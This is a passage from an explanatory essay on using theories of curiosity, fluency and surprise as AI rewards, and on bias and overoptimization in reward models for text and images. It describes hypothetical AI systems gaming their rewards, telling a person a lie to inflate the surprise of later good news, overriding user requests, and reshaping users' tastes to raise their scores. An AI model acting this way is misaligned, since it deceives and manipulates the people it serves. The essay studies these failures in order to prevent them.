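so people lose at most 2ε, however hard the system searches. Compression progress doesn't meet this condition when the system can generate its own data, because a longer encrypted message always saves more bits. It may meet it when the system only chooses among songs that people have written, since no composer has hidden a million bits in a ballad. Reward models trained on human ratings can fail in the same way when a system optimizes hard for their scores.

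### Blank screens and false alarms

The two related theories, processing fluency and relative fluency, also lead to extremes. A system that maximized processing fluency would prefer a blank screen to any picture and one sustained note to any melody. If it had to show faces, it would show the average face. It could also change the audience instead of the object. Repetition makes things easier to process, so the system might play one song everywhere until people had heard little else. A system that maximized relative fluency could instead lead people to expect something very difficult and then show them something trivial.

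A system that maximizes resolved surprise would be rewarded for producing endless riddles, since each needs only a misleading setup and an explanation, and neither has to be about anything that matters. It could produce misprints and correct them, for example. It would also benefit from first making people believe false things. The news that the woman's brother was alive had a surprisal of one bit. If the system first tells her that he is dead, and she comes to give him only one chance in 1,000 of being alive, the same news has a surprisal of about ten bits. The explanation that the first call was a mistake resolves the surprise completely, so the lie makes the good news score about ten times higher.

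These systems would take their theories further than the theorists intended, since the theorists don't claim that people want as much ease or as many riddles as possible. A developer who used only the formula would leave out any limit on ease or riddles, and would have to add one from another source.

### Noise and fixed tests

Agents rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching noise, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static. Rewarding compression progress instead solves this in principle. Suppose an agent believes that a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time. It needs an average of 1.74 bits to encode each toss. Once it has learned the true odds, it needs 1 bit per toss, and no further learning can reduce this. The agent is rewarded once for the improvement of 0.74 bits per toss, and then gets no more reward from watching the coin.

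Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, tested this with puzzles in which a program has to transform colored grids. Of 32 puzzle families, 24 followed rules the program could learn and 8 were random. A scheduler chose which family to train on, and the researchers varied only the scheduler's reward.

| Reward | Training spent on random puzzles | Accuracy on learnable cells |
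|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 33.8% |
| Progress on a fixed test | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| None (all families equally likely) | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| None (learnable families only) | 0% | 39.1% |

Rewarding prediction error attracted the scheduler to noise, but rewarding progress was only slightly better than choosing families at random. Another curiosity method spent even less time on noise (17.9%) but learned less (34.7%), so avoiding noise doesn't guarantee that an agent finds what is worth learning.

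Mittal and Gupta's main result is a proof that, under two conditions, an agent can't earn more reward than it has really improved. Progress must be measured on fixed test data that the agent can't choose or alter, and reward must be subtracted when its predictions get worse. If the agent's prediction loss on these data goes from 5 to 3, up to 4 and then down to 2, its rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, which is the overall fall from 5 to 2, because the intermediate values always cancel out.

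Both conditions are necessary. If the agent is rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses, it can forget something and learn it again for another reward. In one experiment, such an agent collected a reward of 1.42 while getting slightly worse overall. Progress appeared about 40 times as large when measured on the agent's current training data as it did on the fixed test.

The encryption device exploits a similar gap in how the reward is calculated. Schmidhuber's agent compares its old and new encodings of everything it has seen so far. It gets a reward when the new encoding is shorter, but no penalty when new data make the record longer. With such a penalty, Rayhawk's sequence would lose the agent 1,048,576 bits on arrival and gain it 1,048,556 when it learned the seed, for a net loss of 20 bits. But then every new experience would bring a penalty, and the agent would do best to sit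 in a dark room where nothing happens, which Schmidhuber wanted his agents to find boring.

A fixed test avoids the problems of the device and the dark room. If the test contains no encrypted messages, the agent gets no reward for decrypting them, and sitting in the dark doesn't improve its predictions. However, the agent could memorize the test data. In one experiment, a program trained directly on its 24 test items appeared to improve by 2.39, while its predictions on new data got worse by 1.50. An agent that never sees the test data can still exploit its scores if it receives enough of them, but rounding the scores or using fresh samples prevented this in the experiments.

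Somebody also has to choose the test data. Leaving out encrypted messages has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero in Looks's formula, and including novels gives them a positive weight. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their proof doesn't guarantee that the test covers everything a developer cares about. A fixed test also limits the total reward, since an agent that has learned everything it can from the test has no reason to explore further. This limit is acceptable for measuring whether a system has improved, but it makes a fixed test a poor model of human curiosity.

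### Interesting to whom?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber later defined interestingness as the progress a learner can still expect, but this doesn't rule out the encryption device. An AI that knows a key is coming expects to make a lot of progress when it arrives. Herrmann and Schmidhuber rate an object as most interesting when it reveals a pattern in what the learner has already stored, which the key to an old encrypted message does.

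Their rule of favoring whatever brought a breakthrough most recently would also keep the AI at the device, because its last breakthrough there is never older than the previous key. In their analysis, the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. They confirmed the effect of recency by running every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one minimal language.

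Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the objection that their measure ignores what an object is about. They reply that taking account of content amounts to choosing different assumptions about which data are likely. A learner that recognizes a mathematical proof, for example, can expect steady progress from it. This helps the learner predict where it will make progress. But even an AI that predicted exactly how many bits the device was about to save would still need a way to judge whether that progress was worth having. Looks's weights provide one, and they have to come from people.

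This matters less for Herrmann and Schmidhuber's purpose, which is to help AI systems choose their own training material. They accept that such a system's interests may differ from people's, though they think the two might eventually converge.

This clarifies the theory of human interest more than it retreats from it. The 2008 theory already made interest depend on the observer, and the new paper still appeals to everyday speech, where people call something interesting when they feel it holds further secrets. But the new paper gives up the shortcut of measuring progress with a machine's compressor and treating the result as human taste.

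A developer could instead make the person's own compression progress the goal. That would make the encryption device useless, because people can't decrypt messages in their heads. It would also limit how far the score could exceed the value it is meant to measure, since people can learn only so much in an hour. But the system might still invent a new alphabet or card game every morning, each just regular enough to master by evening, and never teach anyone anything about the world. Some people would enjoy this for a while, but it would earn the same score as a day spent learning as many bits of medicine, or of a language their neighbors speak.

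The new definition also suggests an experiment on people. If they judge interest as Herrmann and Schmidhuber's learner should, their interest in a puzzle should depend mainly on how recently they had an insight into it, and hardly at all on the insight's size. An experimenter could vary the two separately by giving hints of different sizes at different times, then asking people how interested they are in continuing. A large effect of size would show that people don't follow this simple rule, and that a developer would need to find out what people expect from each kind of puzzle. It would not refute the theory outright, because Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter for richly structured things such as living organisms or the weather.

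## Do learned reward models already favor the familiar, and can other terms correct them?

Human raters can lead a reward model to favor processing fluency, the ease with which text is read, even if nobody intends it. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers and tend to pick the one that is easier to read. The reward model learns to give easy, familiar text a higher score, and a system trained on those scores learns to write more of it.

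### How much do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They write the reward r for an answer y to a request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x)

plus noise. Here r_true is the answer's real quality, p(y | x) is the probability a base model gives the answer, and α is the weight of the bias. A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text, before developers train it to be an assistant. The second term is therefore the answer's surprisal with a minus sign, much like Schmidhuber's beauty, and a positive α means that raters give extra credit for predictability.

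To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more predictable answer tended to get the higher rating for overall helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When two answers differed in predictability by one standard deviation, the more predictable one was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

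Some of this may be good judgment rather than bias. A clear, well-organized answer is more helpful than a rambling one that is equally correct, and it is probably also easier to predict. The answers mostly gave useful information, so the estimate doesn't show how raters judge jokes or stories. In a second test, five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52 to 62% of pairs from four data sets. That test did not control for quality at all, and GPT-4, not people, had judged the pairs in one of the data sets.

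### From a slight preference to a single joke

Developers usually train a system to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model they started with. A number β sets how strongly they penalize straying. With the reward above, the ideal result of this training is

new p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model generates four equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

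| Strength of the bias | γ | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Two users get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| α = β | 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 39% |
| α = 4β | 5 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% | 66% |
| α = 9β | 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 90% |

In the last row, nearly everyone hears the first joke, although it is no better than the others. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

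However, the estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while γ applies to the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. If β is 0.1, γ is then about 1.06 rather than 6.7, and the first joke's share would rise only from 40% to 41%. For a 20-token joke, γ would be about 1.3. A smaller β would increase the effect, but the measured bias doesn't show that raters alone could cause a collapse like the one in the last row.

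### Time is a river

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' outputs are. They gave 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. They scored the similarity of the responses using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with 1 as the maximum score. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two models from the same company produced exactly the same sentence.

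*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined what a similarity of 0.8 means. Two responses to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Pairs that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some sameness, but much less than one would infer from the raw numbers.

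Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in the original study's 2,150 responses. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study shows how often people today would do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

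### Are the raters to blame?

Developers typically turn a base model into an assistant by first training it to imitate example answers, then training it on comparisons between answers. Only the second stage uses raters' preferences directly, so researchers can check which stage the narrowing happens in.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, did this for two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, using 1,389 very short stories. They measured each story's surprisal per token with a base model from the other family. Compared with the base models' stories, surprisal after the imitation stage was 9.2% lower for OLMo-2 and 24.9% lower for Zephyr. After training on comparisons, it was 7.0% and 24.0% lower. By this measure, all the loss of surprise came before the models had learned from any comparison.

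However, each family's own fully trained model predicted stories written after the second stage even better, so that stage did move the writing towards a house style. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) instead found that diversity shrinks most in the first stage for some models and in the second for others, and that some models produce outputs that are too varied.

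Some repetition has nothing to do with preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that should have picked evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. It attributes this to instruction tuning, and a taste for familiar prose seems an unlikely cause. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes of sameness in text, and how much it contributes is unknown.

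### Pretty faces and *The Scream*

The evidence that raters introduce bias is stronger for pictures, but it doesn't point to a preference for familiarity. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. They tended to rank the photograph they found more attractive above the other, even when told to judge only image quality. The effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Faces they rated as more familiar did not rank significantly higher, although a study this size could have missed a modest effect.

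Reward models for images have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited photographs to change one of 40 facial traits at a time. For four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the trait most strongly correlated with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. It did not stand out in two comparison models not trained on such preferences.

Optimizing for these scores can then override the user's request. The researchers asked the image generator PixArt-α for an unattractive face and steered it towards higher scores from HPSv2.1, one of the reward models. Another network's estimate of the faces' average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

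In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with other kinds of picture. They wrote 300 requests for deliberately unappealing images, with features such as murky light or clashing colors. HPSv3, a newer reward model, gave the higher score to the image that fit the request better in only 38% of pairs. CLIP, the general model that several reward models build on, did so in 91%, so the requests were not too hard to interpret. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images typically score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would put them tenth among twelve image generators on HPSv3's own leaderboard.

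How developers choose ratings can strengthen such a bias. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on image pairs where agreement among raters exceeded 95%. This reduces noise but also removes cases where people's tastes really differ.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and found that the scores of reward models for text also correlated less with the average rating when the raters disagreed or when the responses were about equally good. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because differences in average ratings are mostly noise when the responses are about equally good. But in these cases even a slight preference for the familiar can also decide which response scores higher.

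### When the score rises and the picture gets worse

A system may produce glossy images because raters like gloss or because it has found an error in the reward model, as in the earlier example of a search that finds a freak item. Developers can tell which by showing the final images to new raters. If the new raters like the images, the bias is in human taste, and if they don't, the system has overoptimized the score.

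*Pref-GRPO* (2025) gives a clear case of overoptimization. When an image generator was trained on HPSv2 scores, the scores kept rising, but after about 160 training steps the pictures became severely over-saturated. With another reward model, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. If raters' taste were the only cause, both reward models should have pushed the generator in roughly the same direction.

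The training method made the problem worse. It compares several images made from the same request and divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. Four images with scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 therefore produce the same training signal as four with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the generator learns strongly from differences too small to mean anything. The researchers instead rewarded each image for winning comparisons with the others, which preserved the generator's original style.

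Checking the pictures with other reward models can also reveal overoptimization. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), searching for images with higher aesthetic scores steadily lowered their scores on two reward models not used in the search. This check can miss a problem if the reward models share a bias, as most do for attractive faces. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on several reward models together only partly prevents overoptimization, and that the images often contained visible defects. Adding a small model trained to detect such defects made the images more realistic.

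### Removing one bias at a time

If developers know about a bias, they can try to subtract it. Mannering and colleagues estimated how attractive each face was and adjusted the reward model's score accordingly. For one generator's images, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09 while changing the scores only slightly. But they measured this on finished images, and a system trained on the adjusted score might learn to exploit something else.

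Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can cause other problems. Reward models for text often favor long answers, so they trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter but also more overconfident, and it answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage. When they trained the model without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was the cause.

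Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or gone too far. After training, a system gives answers that differ from those in the collection, and the damage appears only in the new answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it worked. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward first, then measuring the quality of the new answers and several of their other features. The same test applies to any term a developer adds to make answers more novel or surprising.

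### Paying for novelty

Adding a novelty bonus of −λ log p(y | x) to the reward in the formula for typicality bias changes the exponent to γ = 1 + (α − λ)/β. If λ equals α, γ is 1, and the four coffee jokes return to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If λ equals α + β, γ is 0, and the system tells all four equally often. If λ is larger than that, γ is negative, and the originally rarest joke becomes the most common.

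Gibberish is the rarest text, so a novelty bonus favors it most. If γ is −1, a random string with a probability of one in a billion becomes 400 million times as likely as the first joke, unless its low quality outweighs the bonus. The bonus therefore works only if the rest of the reward reliably penalizes nonsense. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to produce less predictable stories for a follow-up experiment. Their methods spoiled so many stories that they had too few good ones left for a fair comparison. They cite earlier work in which making a model's word choices more random increased incoherence more than novelty.

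*Verbalized Sampling* also cites two attempts from 2025 to build variety into training. Chung and colleagues tried to make models more diverse, and Ismayilzada and colleagues trained for several aspects of creativity at once. Combining aspects makes sense because rewarding novelty without quality leads to gibberish, while rewarding only quality may lead a model back to the same joke. But each new aspect needs its own measure and weight, and a model can exploit errors in any of them.

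Zhang and colleagues avoid extra training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They argue that the most typical single joke is always the same one, but the most typical list with probabilities has to contain a range of jokes. Thirty people per task rated how different the two outputs in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
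|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list provides nearly all the benefit, and the probabilities add little. The raters judged only how different the outputs were, not which they enjoyed more. A language model scored the jokes' quality at 82.8 out of 100 with the new method and 84.0 without it. For stories, the scores were 56.5 and 59.3. So the method makes outputs more varied but slightly lowers their estimated quality, and the study doesn't show that people like them better.

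Other changes of wording also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and many more responses were hard to classify. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any better.

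Developers could also add a curiosity bonus, which rewards a system during training for outputs it has rarely produced or cannot yet predict. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that counting rare outputs requires a rule for which outputs are similar enough to count as the same. A system rewarded only for variety also ends up producing everything equally often, including outputs nobody wants. Another kind of bonus rewards outputs on which several models' predictions disagree, because disagreement suggests there is something left to learn. These bonuses may help a system explore during training, but they don't measure what is new to a reader, and neither does compression progress measured with a machine's own compressor.

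### Asking a language model what is interesting

OMNI, a 2023 framework, asked a language model what people would find interesting and used the answers to choose what an artificial agent should learn next. The goal was to keep the agent learning, so OMNI's success doesn't show that people would enjoy the results. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the approach to be least reliable in fields people have not yet explored, where human writing gives little indication of which ideas are dead ends.

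Developers now often use language models to judge creative writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes such judges favor predictable stories. At each stage of training, they showed the models pairs of intact stories and asked which was better. On the pairs that differed most in predictability, the estimated preference for the more predictable story never grew by as much as one percentage point. The study was small, and the growth could have been as large as about five points, but they found no sign of the strong shift they were looking for.

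The trained judges had a different problem when asked which story was more creative. A basic check paired each story with a copy whose words were in random order. Both base models passed, but every trained judge failed, and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. All the models passed when asked which story was better. These models had only about 7 billion parameters, and today's leading models would probably notice scrambled text. But the result shows that a judge can seem to measure creativity while rewarding something else.

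Training also made the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order. Other studies, however, suggest that judges favor familiar text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study in which judges scored text higher than people did when the judges could easily predict it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favor the recognizable styles of the models whose answers were in their training data. A judge's preference for familiar text can therefore come from the text it was trained on rather than from human raters.

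### A reward model for one person

If half the users like familiar answers and the other half prefer novel ones just as strongly, a single reward model may suit neither half. Because people share so little of their taste in art, a separate reward model for each person could in principle predict preferences much better than a general one.

A personalized model would first have to find out what each person likes. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) examined a system that learned by trial and error which questions to ask new users. For the same medical task, it asked eight people with very different preferences, including an engineer, an artist and a doctor, the same three questions in the same order. It had learned a single sequence that worked reasonably well on average, and it did not adapt to anyone's answers.

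The other obstacle is the number of ratings needed from each person. Conwell and colleagues predicted individual taste only moderately well, even with more than 200 ratings per person. A reward model trained on a user's ratings of ten pictures will have more errors for a system to exploit. A developer could limit this by starting with the general model and adjusting it only as the user's ratings accumulate, but at first someone with unusual taste would get what the average person likes.

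Training an image generator on a narrower taste may not make it less flexible. Flux Krea's developers trained it to match their own preferences instead of a general standard, partly to avoid the usual AI look. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it followed requests for unappealing images better than the other versions of Flux. But it also started from a less heavily trained model than those versions did, which may explain the difference.

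### Changing the user's taste

A person's taste changes with experience, but all these remedies treat it as something fixed for a system to discover. A system rewarded for a user's delight or learning can raise its score by changing the user.

Brielmann and Dayan's model shows how this could happen. Suppose pictures differ only in glossiness, on a scale from 0 to 10. A user's expectations center on 4, with a standard deviation of 1, and each picture moves the center a quarter of the way towards that picture's glossiness. After a generator shows the user ten pictures with a glossiness of 8, the user's expectations center on about 7.8, so these pictures are almost as easy to process as possible. The pictures the user used to find easiest, with a glossiness of 4, are now about 10 bits harder. If ease determines liking and the developer collects new ratings then, the ratings will show that the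 user prefers glossy pictures, and the next reward model will learn this preference as if the user had always had it.

Guo and colleagues call a related process reversed alignment, because the user adapts to the system and the average taste it has learned. They also apply the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple score replaces a richer value in people's thinking, as when someone who wanted to be healthy starts to care about their step count instead. An artist who repeatedly asks for a bleak picture and gets a cheerful one may conclude that wanting a bleak one was a mistake. The researchers argue for these effects but did not measure whether anyone's taste changed. Mannering and colleagues cite some indirect evidence from social media, where people who see more attractive faces tend to become less satisfied with their own bodies.

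Mittal and Gupta prove that an agent's reward can't exceed its real improvement, but their proof requires a test that the agent can't alter. When the score is a person's pleasure, that person is the test, and everything the system shows them changes them a little.

Guo and colleagues propose that image generators may follow popular taste by default but should follow requests that depart from it. Some existing generators already do both, so the proposal doesn't have to make conventionally attractive pictures worse. It protects people who can describe what they want, but does less for someone who accepts the default every day and gradually stops wanting anything else.

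A developer could instead score each output by the taste the user had before using the system. This would remove the incentive to make the user easier to please. But the system would get no credit for helping someone learn to enjoy Schoenberg's twelve-tone music if it had sounded like noise to them before. Under a learning-based theory of taste, people's preferences change as they discover new patterns, so scoring by their earlier preferences would exclude much of what is valuable under that theory.

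Developers could at least measure the change by giving some users the system's selections and others a deliberately varied mix, then asking both groups several months later to rate the same new pictures. If the first group liked a narrower range, the system would have made its users easier to please. The developers could then show those users how their ratings had changed and ask whether they were glad, although people who have come to love glossy pictures may well say yes.
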